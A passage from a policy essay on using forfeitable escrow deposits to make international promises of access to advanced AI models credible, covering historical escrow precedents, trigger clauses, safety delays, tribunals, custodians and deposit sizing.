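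The compensation fund for victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait also fits the pattern. Its payments stopped for several years, but only after the Oil-for-Food account had closed.

The money in Qatar was already captured, but it was not paid out. Captured money is paid out reliably only if no government that might object has to approve the payment. The installments and the money in Sudan's escrow needed such approval and were paid anyway, because the United States wanted what it was getting in return.

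States also sometimes acted again when they had a reason to. Libya's 2008 settlement brought in $1.5 billion about eleven weeks after it was signed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). By then, the Lockerbie escrow was empty, and Libya's reason to pay was the threat of losing other property in the United States.

The United States has also paid Iran without having put up a deposit. *Iran receives $43 mln in damages from US government* (Otagh Iran Online, 2023) reports the payment, citing an Iranian government legal office that had no obvious reason to invent it. The money compensated Iran for property that the United States had not returned after the Algiers Accords, and was probably the tribunal's 2020 award with interest. Iran announced the payment in October 2023, days before the United States and Qatar blocked the $6 billion in Doha.

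Washington paid Iran from its own funds after a tribunal found that it owed the money, but blocked Iran's own money when no tribunal was involved. This suggests that a binding ruling can matter as much as money already held in an account. The comparison is rough, because the blocked sum was about 140 times larger and the attack on Israel had made releasing it politically very difficult. The payment was also slow, coming more than 40 years after the Accords.

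The pattern therefore has two conditions: the owner cannot withdraw the money, and its release does not need approval from a government with a reason to refuse. The second condition is partly circular, since a government with a strong enough reason to refuse usually will. Still, the two conditions explain why moving money abroad was enough for American claimants in 1981 but not for Iran in 2023.

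### The limits of the sample

Seven accounts are too few to separate the effects of seven features, which could occur in 128 combinations. The security account had nearly all of them: captured money, a protected custodian, automatic payment, an independent tribunal, a top-up rule and claimants in the United States. Its success might depend on one of these or on several together.

The seven accounts are not independent cases. Iran owned the money in four of them, and the United States was involved in all seven. The money in Qatar had come from the same system of restricted oil payments as the 2014 installments. Much of the evidence also comes from American government lawyers. Ronald Bettauer, whose article supplies many of the dates for the Sudan settlement, appeared for the United States in both cases about the security account.

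Schwartz, who took part in the talks with Libya, writes that in international relations "history serves as our only laboratory". Even the Libyan case was unusual, because it was the first time under current law that the United States had taken a country off the terrorism list without a change of government.

Selection bias is probably the most serious problem. States opened these accounts only when both sides already wanted a deal, so the sample leaves out any deals that a demand for escrow may have prevented. Iraq was nearly one of these cases. It was able to hold out for five years partly because it earned about $2.6 billion selling oil to Jordan outside the sanctions before Oil-for-Food began. Its account, the largest in the table, might never have opened without Hussein Kamel's defection.

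## Who would decide that AI access is late

An oil inspector could measure a tanker's cargo, and nuclear inspectors could weigh Iran's enriched uranium. Some forms of AI access are almost as easy to check. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, and a state that was promised model weights can tell whether it has a working copy. Access is harder to check when the model stays on the developer's machines, which is the arrangement that the state making the promise is most likely to offer. That kind of access can be slow, rationed, restricted to certain subjects or unavailable for a week, so the two states have to agree in advance on what counts as late.

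### A sample trigger clause

Suppose two governments had signed an access deal in April 2026, just after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The trigger for the deposit might read:

> (1) By noon UTC on January 1, 2027, users chosen by the receiving state will be able to send requests to Claude Mythos Preview or another model of its class. (2) Each month, these users may together send 1 trillion tokens and receive 200 billion. (3) In the first week of January, the receiving state will give the model 5,000 tasks that both states have approved. The promising state has delivered access if the model answers at least 99 percent of requests and completes at least 70 percent of the tasks. (4) If the model fails, the custodian will pay the receiving state a tenth of the deposit, and another tenth for each further month until the model passes.

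Developers measure and price model use in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. In June 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received for its newest models of this class, so the monthly quota would cost $20 million.

If the deal sets no quota, the state that promised access could open it and then ration it. Anthropic could not predict demand for Fable 5, so it planned to include the model in its subscription plans for only two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity. A government with no guaranteed quota might also be told to wait for capacity.

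The receiving state can run this test without seeing the developer's secrets. But it could cheat, for example by sending its requests over a bad connection, so a third party should be able to repeat the test from another country.

### How the clause would age

This clause would be out of date before it took effect, so the promising state could recover its deposit by supplying a model the developer had already replaced twice. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. By October it was offering Mythos 5.1 to approved security professionals.

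Tests can also become outdated as models improve. Outlook Business reports that AI models had a 20 percent success rate in 2024 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published research. Fifteen months later they had saturated it, with scores too high for the test to distinguish good models from better ones. A pass mark of 70 percent would have been far out of reach at the start of that period and easy for any leading model by the end.

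A comparison would last longer. The receiving state could give the same tasks to the promised service and to the best model that an ordinary customer in the promising state can buy that day. The promised service would fail if it scored more than 3 percentage points lower. The test needs many tasks because even two identical services will rarely get the same score. If each completes about 70 percent of its tasks, chance alone would make the promised service fail about 15 percent of the time with 500 tasks, but only about once in 2,000 tests with 5,000 tasks.

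This comparison measures the parity that Leicht favours, so the deal would also need a fixed minimum to cover a model that nobody can buy. Between April 7 and June 9, 2026, for example, only Anthropic's partners and a few dozen other organisations could use a Mythos-class model. All eleven launch partners that Anthropic named were American, but ordinary customers had no access in any country.

The deal also has to specify which customers the receiving state's access will be compared with. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by training another one on its answers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. This happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. But at launch it applied to most requests about biology and chemistry, so a foreign medical institute would mostly have been using the older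 model. American customers had the same filters, so the institute would have had parity with them, but not with the researchers Anthropic planned to give a version without the biology filters. A receiving state that wants that version should name it in the agreement.

### Safety delays and stalling

A state that promised access and misses its deadline will probably say that the model isn't safe to release, and it may be right. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is a fairly convincing example of a delay for safety reasons. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said it would not make such models widely available until it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs, and it set no date for that.

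Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a model publicly. But the delay ended when Anthropic had a remedy for the problem it had described, and most American customers had waited as long as foreign ones.

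Those signs are not conclusive. Anthropic alone decided when its safeguards were good enough, and its chosen partners had a nine-week head start. A state that wanted to stall could likewise keep a model from the public while its own agencies used it, then announce a remedy whenever it chose. It would be better evidence of good faith if the state that promised access and its companies were not using the model either.

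The US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June is harder to classify. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the reported flaw in Fable 5's safeguards narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. But the government's concern was plausible, because Britain's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a general method of defeating the safeguards.

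The order barred only foreign nationals, but Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) later reported that, when the restrictions ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. An inspector can check whether a company has fixed a flaw in its safeguards, but not whether a model suits American interests.

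In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of delay. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

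That wait would not necessarily make access late, because customers could use the new model for other work in the meantime. The wait would matter to a receiving state that wanted the model for its own AI research, but the two states could add 90 days to the deadline for that use, provided that the promising state's own companies also had to wait.

Two other steps Anthropic announced would be a bigger problem for an access deal. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed the start of training for its next model from November until at least January, although Amodei said no safety incident had prompted this. He said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026,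 *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

A careful developer needs to be able to withhold a model until it is satisfied that the model is safe. But a state that had promised access could stay unsatisfied for as long as it liked. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a related objection to Amodei's first essay on slowing AI. It questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race. The conflict of interest would be greater in an access deal, because the state judging whether the model was safe could gain directly from withholding it.

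The two states could avoid many arguments about motives by limiting safety delays in advance. For example, the deal might allow the promising state a total of 60 days of safety delays over its life. Any further delay would shrink the state's deposit, however good the reason. The 63-day delay between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 would have exceeded that limit by three days.

A forfeitable deposit might tempt a state to release a dangerous model to save its money. A smaller penalty for states that supply a restricted version or their next-best model while they fix the problem would reduce that temptation.

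### Comparing three deciders

The table compares a tribunal of arbitrators, an inspectorate of technical experts and a committee of government representatives.

| | Arbitral tribunal | Technical inspectorate | Political committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often years, but possibly weeks with a strict deadline | Days to test whether access works | A day if members agree, no limit if they don't |
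| Secrets it must see | Evidence for the excuse, perhaps including intelligence | Usage records, and the model itself if its identity is in doubt | None, though members may have their own intelligence |
| How a party could obstruct it | Refuse to appoint arbitrators, ask for more time or withhold evidence | Keep inspectors out, or give their accounts better service | Vote no |

An inspectorate is the best choice to decide whether access works. It could repeat the receiving state's test from accounts that the developer can't recognise. Checking that the developer is running the promised model is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes secure areas on chips, called trusted execution environments, that could run only code both sides had approved and keep sensitive data hidden from both. Inspectors could use them to confirm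 that the model they tested is the one customers use, without taking a copy.

Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. They think physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology, and that interviews and whistleblowers would also help. Their proposals are mainly for detecting forbidden AI development and do not cover benefit sharing. Late access should be easier to detect than a secret training run, because the receiving state will notice within minutes if the model stops responding.

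The inspectorate might still be unable to tell whether a safety reason was genuine. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, an idea modelled on bank supervision (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). These evaluators could tell whether a company had found a real problem or was looking for an excuse. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

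The evaluators would also learn secrets that the promising state wanted to keep from the receiving state, and the receiving state might not trust evaluators that the promising state had licensed. One solution is for both states to approve the evaluators, who would report only whether a documented safety problem existed on the due date.

A tribunal is better suited to judging excuses, because it can hear both sides and weigh conflicting evidence. The tribunal in The Hague was far too slow for this purpose, but arbitrators can work faster. In Britain, either party to a construction contract can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The loser must comply immediately, even if it plans to contest the decision later in court or arbitration.

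Speed would also help preserve evidence. Anthropic keeps users' requests to Mythos-class models, and the answers, for 30 days and then deletes them in almost all cases. If a promising state claimed it had cut off access because the receiving state misused the model, those records might be the best evidence. The tribunal would have to order the developer to preserve them before the 30 days ran out. The receiving state would also have to let the arbitrators read what its users had asked, which could be as sensitive as the developer's secrets.

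A committee is the worst of the three at ruling on a breach. If it needed both governments to agree, the promising state could veto the loss of its own deposit, much as any member of the Iraq sanctions committee could hold up a contract. A committee would be more useful for updating the deal, for example by replacing an old test. If its members disagreed, the existing terms would still apply.

### National security exceptions

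Few governments would promise access to powerful AI without an exception for national security. Such an exception can be difficult to police. World trade rules, for example, let a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel held that it could review whether those circumstances existed.

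In 2022, other panels rejected the American claim that security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States refused to remove the tariffs and appealed to a body that had no members left, because Washington had blocked new appointments. An access deal with a similar security exception would need a way to appoint arbitrators if one state refused to cooperate.

It would also help to separate the right to withhold a model from the right to recover the deposit. A state that promised access could invoke national security whenever it wanted but would still forfeit the deposit, just as the United States had to pay for the Iranian military equipment it lawfully kept.

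Forfeiting the deposit even when a state cites security would also make it more expensive to use security as a pretext for delaying access. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use access to AI to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. If a security claim saved the deposit, a state that had promised access could apply that pressure for free.

A promising state would reasonably object to paying if the receiving state had created the danger, for example by passing the model to a third country. The agreement could require the deposit to be returned once the tribunal found the receiving state responsible.

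### Promising what companies own

The governments most likely to promise AI access don't own the models. Dennis and colleagues define "frontier AI states" as countries that host the companies developing the most advanced models. The US government blocked foreign access to Fable 5 with one order, but it would probably have much more trouble making Anthropic release a model the company thought was unsafe.

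If the agreement excused delays caused by companies, a government could quietly encourage one. Not excusing them is harsher on the promising state, which might lose its deposit because a company had been careful. But it makes more sense, because that state chose to make the promise and can sign contracts with its companies beforehand, while the receiving state has no control over them.

The promising state can reduce its risk by promising a level of performance instead of a particular company's model. If one developer paused its releases, the promising state could then supply a rival's model. The receiving state might lose little by accepting the substitute. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

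### Who has to prove what

The deal must also settle what happens to the deposit during a dispute. The two states could require a finding of breach before the custodian pays, which protects the promising state from losing money by mistake. Or they could make forfeiture automatic when the model fails its test, unless the promising state proves a valid excuse. This puts the burden of proof on the state that paid the deposit, as in Gerber and Wichardt's scheme.

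Suppose that stalling for a year is worth $2 billion to the state that promised access, and its deposit is $3 billion. If the custodian needs a finding that access is late before the deposit is forfeited, and the state thinks it has a 50 percent chance of preventing one, its expected loss is $1.5 billion and it will stall. If forfeiture is automatic and the state sees only a 20 percent chance of getting a false excuse accepted, its expected loss is $2.4 billion and it will deliver.

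Automatic forfeiture could also cost an honest state its deposit. If the state has a 10 percent chance of running into a genuine safety problem, and a 20 percent chance of being unable to prove it when it does, it has a 2 percent chance of losing its deposit unfairly. On a $3 billion deposit, that is an expected loss of $60 million. This seems a reasonable price for a promise that the other side can believe, although a finance ministry might consider it too high.

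The receiving state could also abuse automatic forfeiture, by making the test fail or refusing to appoint an arbitrator to hear the other state's excuse. The inspectorate should therefore have to confirm the failure before any money moves. If either state obstructed the tribunal, an outside authority could fill the empty seat, and the tribunal could decide without that state's evidence.

The custodian could also wait 60 days after a confirmed failure before paying, to give the promising state time to prove its excuse. If the tribunal had not ruled by then, the custodian would pay, and the promising state could try to recover the money later. A poor receiving state might already have spent it, so the custodian could keep part of each payment until the tribunal ruled.

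## How large an AI access deposit must be and who could hold it

The deposit has to be worth more than what the state making the promise expects to gain by waiting. With advanced AI, that gain might be billions of dollars a month, and it might grow while the deposit is held. Patell and Guest's idea of backing American restraint with escrow raises a similar problem.

### Escrow for a promise of restraint

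Patell and Guest worry that a rival might start a preventive war if it thought the United States was about to build AI powerful enough to threaten its survival. Backing a promise of restraint with escrow could reassure the rival. Patell and Guest call the escrow a reducible cost because a state pays it at the start and can recover it later. The political scientist Kai Quek's example of a reducible cost is building bomb shelters, which are expensive but reduce a government's losses if it goes to war.

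In Patell and Guest's model, State A places assets worth m in escrow, and State B then decides whether to attack. If B doesn't attack, A gains an overwhelming military advantage. Using that advantage is worth V to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A forfeits the assets if it uses the advantage and gets them back if it doesn't, so an aggressive government nets V − m from using it and zero from not using it. An aggressive government therefore keeps a promise not to use the advantage only if m is at least V, which is essentially Gerber and Wichardt's condition for a climate deposit.

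In the model, aggressive and restrained governments both pay the deposit because the alternative is war. Willingness to pay, which Druzin treats as evidence of good faith, therefore doesn't distinguish between them. If a deposit were the only way to obtain another country's restraint, a state that promised restraint but planned to stall would also pay, as long as it expected to gain more than it lost. The receiving state therefore has to rely on the size of the deposit.

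Whoever sets the deposit also has to consider who will be in office on the delivery date. Patell and Guest allow for a chance that a restrained government, State A, turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. State B should attack if that chance is greater than c/L, where c is B's loss from a war and L is its loss if A broke its promise. If a broken promise would hurt B ten times as much as a war, B can tolerate at most a 10 percent chance. The stakes in an access deal are lower, but the JCPOA showed how much can change after an election. The deposit should be large enough to deter the least cooperative government likely to be in power on the delivery date, even if a different government signs the deal.

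One of the three difficulties Patell and Guest see with escrow is deciding when the United States should get its assets back, because a promise never to attack has no end date. The United States could wait until it had recovered the assets and attack the next day. The refund date is easier to set in an access deal, which has a delivery date, although a promise of several years' access would still need a refund in installments.

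Setting the amount is also difficult. A sum large enough to deter an aggressive government may be politically impossible, and AI could make a country so rich that a sum that seems huge today becomes trivial. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using assets that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Increasing the deposit depends on repeated payments, which Iran stopped making in 1992.

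Finally, a state with powerful AI might take its assets back by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the custodian could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed a breach, so the state would have to attack its victim and the custodian at the same time. In an access deal, the state is more likely to threaten a bank than to launch a military raid. Acting quickly would help there too, because the state can't pressure a custodian into withholding money that the custodian has already paid out.

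### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose that delay is worth $1 billion a month to the promising state, which sees a 50 percent chance that the custodian will pay when it should. Each month of delay must then cost at least $2 billion, because half of $2 billion is $1 billion. A deposit that covers two years has to hold 24 of these payments, or $48 billion. Other assumptions give very different sums:

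| Gain from delay | Chance that the custodian pays | Forfeit per month | Deposit for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion a month | 50% | $2 billion | $48 billion |
| $1 billion a month, doubling in year two | 50% | $2 billion, then $4 billion | $72 billion |
| $1 billion a month | 90% | $1.1 billion | $27 billion |
| $1 billion a month, doubling in year two | 90% | $1.1 billion, then $2.2 billion | $40 billion |
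| $1 billion a month | 10% | $10 billion | $240 billion |

The last row uses the odds from the earlier example, in which a Qatari bank gives in to Washington nine times out of ten. Raising the chance of payment from 50 to 90 percent reduces the deposit by about $21 billion, so a receiving state may gain more by negotiating hard over the custodian than over the amount.

A smaller deposit can fail because the promising state can delay for longer than it covers. At $2 billion for each month of delay, a $12 billion deposit would cover six months. But the state could stall for two years, gain $24 billion and expect to lose only $6 billion. The deposit has to cover the whole period in which delay is profitable, which makes long deals very expensive. If the gain doubled every year, a four-year deposit would have to be $360 billion, with more than half of that for the final year.

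The agreement could instead make the state that made the promise forfeit the whole $48 billion on the first day of delay. This would deter delay very strongly until the deadline, because a state one day late would expect to lose $24 billion. But once the money was gone, the state would still gain $1 billion from each further month of delay, so it would have a reason to keep waiting even if it had missed the deadline by accident. With monthly payments, a state six months late would still have $36 billion in the account and could save it by delivering.

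The payments also have to rise with the gain. If the gain doubles in the second year, 24 equal payments of $3 billion still add up to the required $72 billion. But a state that was already a year late would expect to lose $1.5 billion and gain $2 billion from each further month of delay, so it would stay late.

Real custodians are unlikely to make a fresh decision each month, although the calculation assumes they do. If the bank refuses to pay the first time, the promising state will probably conclude that it can stall indefinitely. If the bank does pay, the state can expect to lose the full $2 billion for every month it stalls, so it will probably deliver quickly.

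### Who could hold the money

A custodian needs protection from anyone who might seize the deposit or forbid its payment. Legal immunity helps against seizure but much less against sanctions.

| Custodian | Protection from seizure | Exposure to dollar sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank of a third country | Usually strong, but courts differ | High if its country depends on dollars |
| Bank for International Settlements | Strong, with exceptions for its customers' claims | High, because it follows applicable sanctions |
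| Development bank | Strong until a court gives a final judgment | High for the World Bank, which borrows heavily in dollars |
| Several custodians together | Depends on each one | Lower only if some can do without dollars |

Courts rarely let creditors seize a foreign central bank's money. When bondholders tried to collect Argentina's debts from its central bank's account in New York, an American appeals court protected the account. But the law it applied covers money that a foreign central bank holds "for its own account", which might not include a deposit held for two other states. And in *Banque Centrale de Turquie v Weston*, Switzerland's highest court upheld attachments against Turkey's central bank. A central bank that held an access deposit would therefore need specific protection, like the immunity the Netherlands gave Algeria's central bank in 1981.

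Even that would not be enough if the custodian's own government wanted to stop the payment. Legal immunity does not protect central bank assets from sanctions (Central Banking, *Central bank assets enjoy ‘99%’ immunity*). The Bank of England released the hostage money within a day in 1981, but it has kept Venezuelan gold from the government in Caracas since 2019. Britain had recognised an opposition leader as president, and both sides claimed the right to instruct the bank. After earthquakes killed 3,811 people, Delcy Rodríguez wrote to King Charles in July to ask for the gold (Lopez, *Venezuela Asks Britain for $1.95bn of Gold Buried Under London*, 2026). Venezuela was still seeking the 31 tonnes in August (Euronews, *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn*, 2026).

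An access agreement could avoid that dispute by telling the custodian to obey the tribunal rather than any government that claims to own the money.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which held the Lockerbie money, has more legal protection. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Host Country Agreement* (2021) bars Britain from seizing or freezing the bank's property in the UK. An exception lets the bank's contractual counterparties sue over banking transactions and enforce a final judgment, which might help a receiving state that had signed the escrow agreement. But the BIS must comply with British sanctions when it deals with other institutions, so Britain might be able to stop it from paying a deposit to a state under sanctions.

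Starting in 2005, Argentina's central bank moved more than $2 billion from New York to the BIS while creditors were pursuing the country, according to Letters Blogatory's *Cases of the Day*. But in March 2022 the BIS suspended the Russian central bank from all its services. A spokesperson said the BIS was following all applicable international sanctions, according to Reuters' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022).

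The BIS is large enough to hold the example's $48 billion deposit. Its *Annual Report* puts its currency deposits at 380 billion special drawing rights at the end of March 2026. A special drawing right, a unit based on several major currencies, is worth somewhat more than a dollar, so the deposit would be roughly a tenth of the total.

The BIS already holds about $4 billion of Afghanistan's reserves for a foundation in Geneva, whose trustees are a US Treasury official, a Swiss diplomat and two Afghan experts. The BIS has no say in how they use the money. Swissinfo reported in early 2025 that the trustees had paid nothing out since the foundation opened in September 2022. They approved a disbursement policy only in June 2026 (Afghan Fund, 2026). A safe account is little use to a receiving state if the people who control it don't release the money.

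Gerber and Wichardt suggested the World Bank as a neutral institution to hold deposits. A clause reproduced in South Africa's *Diplomatic Immunities and Privileges Act* (2001) protects the World Bank's property from seizure until a court has given a final judgment against the bank. The clause also bars member states from suing the bank. This would prevent the state that made the promise from suing to block a payment, but it would also prevent the receiving state from suing to demand one, so they would need another way to settle disputes with the bank.

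The World Bank also has its headquarters in Washington, and the United States is its largest shareholder, so it would be a poor choice to hold an American deposit. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, whose largest shareholder is China, would have the same problem with a Chinese one.

The two states could divide the money among several custodians, for example $12 billion with each of four banks. If each bank has a 50 percent chance of paying and they decide independently, the chance that none of them pays is about 6 percent. But the promising state still expects to lose half the deposit, so splitting it adds no deterrence by itself. Splitting the deposit does help if four governments are harder to pressure than one.

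Sharing control of a single account is riskier. The chance of payment would be about 6 percent if all four banks had to approve it and 69 percent if any two could. In practice, four banks that all feared losing access to dollars would probably make the same decision, so the group should include at least one bank that Washington could not easily punish.

The rules for returning the deposit could also discourage threats. Suppose the custodian must hold the money until a tribunal certifies that the promising state has kept its promise, much as Iran must wait for a certificate before it recovers the rest of the security account. A promising state that frightened the custodian out of paying would still not have its money back. It would have to persuade the custodian to return the deposit in breach of the agreement, which is a much bigger step for a bank than continuing to hold it.

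Whatever a custodian decides, the losing side may sue it. In May, a Moscow court awarded Russia's central bank €200 billion in damages from Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds frozen assets of the bank, and in October a court rejected Euroclear's complaint, according to Коммерсантъ's *Суд в Москве отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) reports that Euroclear had meanwhile sued in Belgium to block the award.

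Teraz.sk's *Rusky súd zamietol odvolanie Euroclear v prípade zmrazených aktív* (2026) calls the Russian ruling against Euroclear largely symbolic because Russian courts have no jurisdiction in the European Union. An American ruling would be much more dangerous for a custodian that does business in the United States.

### Cash, gold or computing power

Holding cash in escrow costs the depositor the difference between its borrowing rate and the rate the deposit earns. On $48 billion, a gap of 2 percentage points would cost $960 million a year. The actual gap might be smaller. Ten-year US government bonds yielded just above 5.05 percent on December 1, 2026, according to Kitco's *Gold retreats toward $3,600 as yields rise, silver holds gains* (2026), and the Afghan Fund's assets grew by about 4.3 percent in 2025. These figures suggest a gap of about 0.75 points, which would cost $360 million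 a year, though the comparison is rough because the dates differ.

If the United States is the promising state, the deposit should probably not be in dollars, because Washington can order American banks to stop dollar payments. Euros or Swiss francs would be safer for the receiving state, and the United States used both to pay Iran in 2016.

Gold in a foreign vault doesn't depend on any payment system, but it earns no interest. If the United States borrowed at 5.05 percent to buy $48 billion of gold, it would pay about $2.4 billion a year in interest. At the December 1 price of about $3,605 an ounce, the deposit would weigh roughly 414 tonnes. The Dutch central bank took six months to transfer 86 tonnes from New York and Ottawa to London (Saha, 2026, *Gold rebounds over 1% as US dollar, yields pull back from highs*).

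The price of gold is also unstable. It fell about 18 percent between September 2 and December 1, including 9 percent in a single week in November, according to *Gold climbs more than 2% as dollar rally pauses* (Shivaprasad 2026). A state that backed its promise with $48 billion of gold on September 2 would have had less than $40 billion three months later, too little to deter stalling in the example. To avoid relying on top-ups, it could start with $60 billion, which would still be worth about $49 billion after the same fall.

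A deposit can also rise in value. Martinez (2026), in *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*, put Venezuela's gold at roughly $4 billion in October, about twice its value in a 2022 British court case. An increase like that would make the deposit a stronger deterrent, but the promising state would also lose more from an unfair ruling.

Patell and Guest consider computing power a promising alternative. The United States could keep AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. It could leave them there indefinitely because they would still be doing useful work. If it broke its promise, the host country might be able to seize or destroy the chips. In an access deal, a host that seized them could let the receiving state use them, which would give that state some of the computing power it needs.

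But chips lose value as better ones appear. If they lost 30 percent a year, $48 billion of chips would be worth less than $24 billion after two years, and by then the state that made the promise might have more to gain from delay. The host would also need engineers and spare parts to run the chips, and the owner might find a way to disable them before the host could use them.

One option Scher and colleagues suggest is to fit new AI chips with locks, so that the chips keep working only if several countries approve. Another is to move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a party left the treaty. Both measures are meant to stop a state that leaves from building dangerous AI, but the locks could also work as an adjustable deposit. If a state that had promised access was late in providing it, a custodian could switch off some of the state's chips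 for each month of delay and switch them back on when access arrived, so the state would lose computing time but keep the chips. Patell and Guest note that similar hardware might take several years to develop.

### Who should receive forfeited money

If a month of access is worth $1.5 billion to the receiving state, the $2 billion forfeit in the example would leave the state $500 million better off for each month that access was late. That would tempt it to allege delay. The forfeit is set this high because the custodian might not pay. Once the custodian has shown that it will pay, the receiving state can count on the full amount, and the temptation grows.

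The promising state has to stand to lose $2 billion for the deterrent to work, but the receiving state doesn't have to get all of it. The agreement could give the receiving state $1 billion and send the other $1 billion to someone else. The receiving state would then recover part of its loss, but would still be better off with the model than with the payment.

If a forfeited deposit went to a UN agency that the promising state already funded, the state could cut its regular contribution by the same amount and lose nothing. If it went to the state's own citizens, they would have a reason to lobby for delay. For them to have a reason to press for action, as the Lockerbie families did, the deal would have to pay them when access arrived on time.

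The receiving state's share could also pay for a substitute, such as rented chips or a rival developer's model. This would replace some of the lost access without giving the government cash to spend on other things, so the government would have less reason to invent a delay. It would work only if another supplier was willing to sell something close to the promised model.

### Why a strong state would agree to pay

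Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept escrow today, and are not sure it should. Some object that reassuring adversaries is an undue concession, but they reply that restraint would serve American interests by making war less likely. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to maximise its ability to win a nuclear war.

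The best case for an access deposit also rests on self-interest. Without a deposit, the receiving state may refuse to restrain itself. If the promising state delivers on time, its main costs are lost interest and the risk of an unfair ruling. With a 2-point interest gap, the $48 billion deposit costs $960 million a year. If there is also a 2 percent chance each year of unfairly losing three monthly payments, or $6 billion, that adds an expected $120 million, for a total of about $1.1 billion a year. If the receiving state's restraint is worth more than that to the promising state and is available only with a deposit, the promising state should post the deposit.

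A deposit may also be less risky than other ways of making the promise believable. For example, the promising state could hand over the model weights before the receiving state restrained itself, which would make stalling impossible. But the promising state could not take the weights back if the receiving state then broke its own promise.

A government might still object to giving up control over when it releases a powerful model. Finke argues that states probably prefer AI agreements with a plausible way out, because their view of the risks may change quickly, and that they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. With a deposit, a state can still change course, but it loses money if it does. In the example, the state that made the promise could keep an unsafe model to itself for as long as it wanted, but it would lose $2 billion of its deposit each month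 until the deposit ran out.

This reasoning is much more persuasive when the receiving state could build dangerous AI itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an AI agreement is more stable if it greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a state that abandons it then loses more of its own security. For that reason, the United States might accept a large deposit to secure China's restraint, but it would have little reason to do so for a small country that could not build such AI. That country would need to offer something else, such as the cheap electricity in Leicht's plan, or negotiate jointly with other countries that want access.
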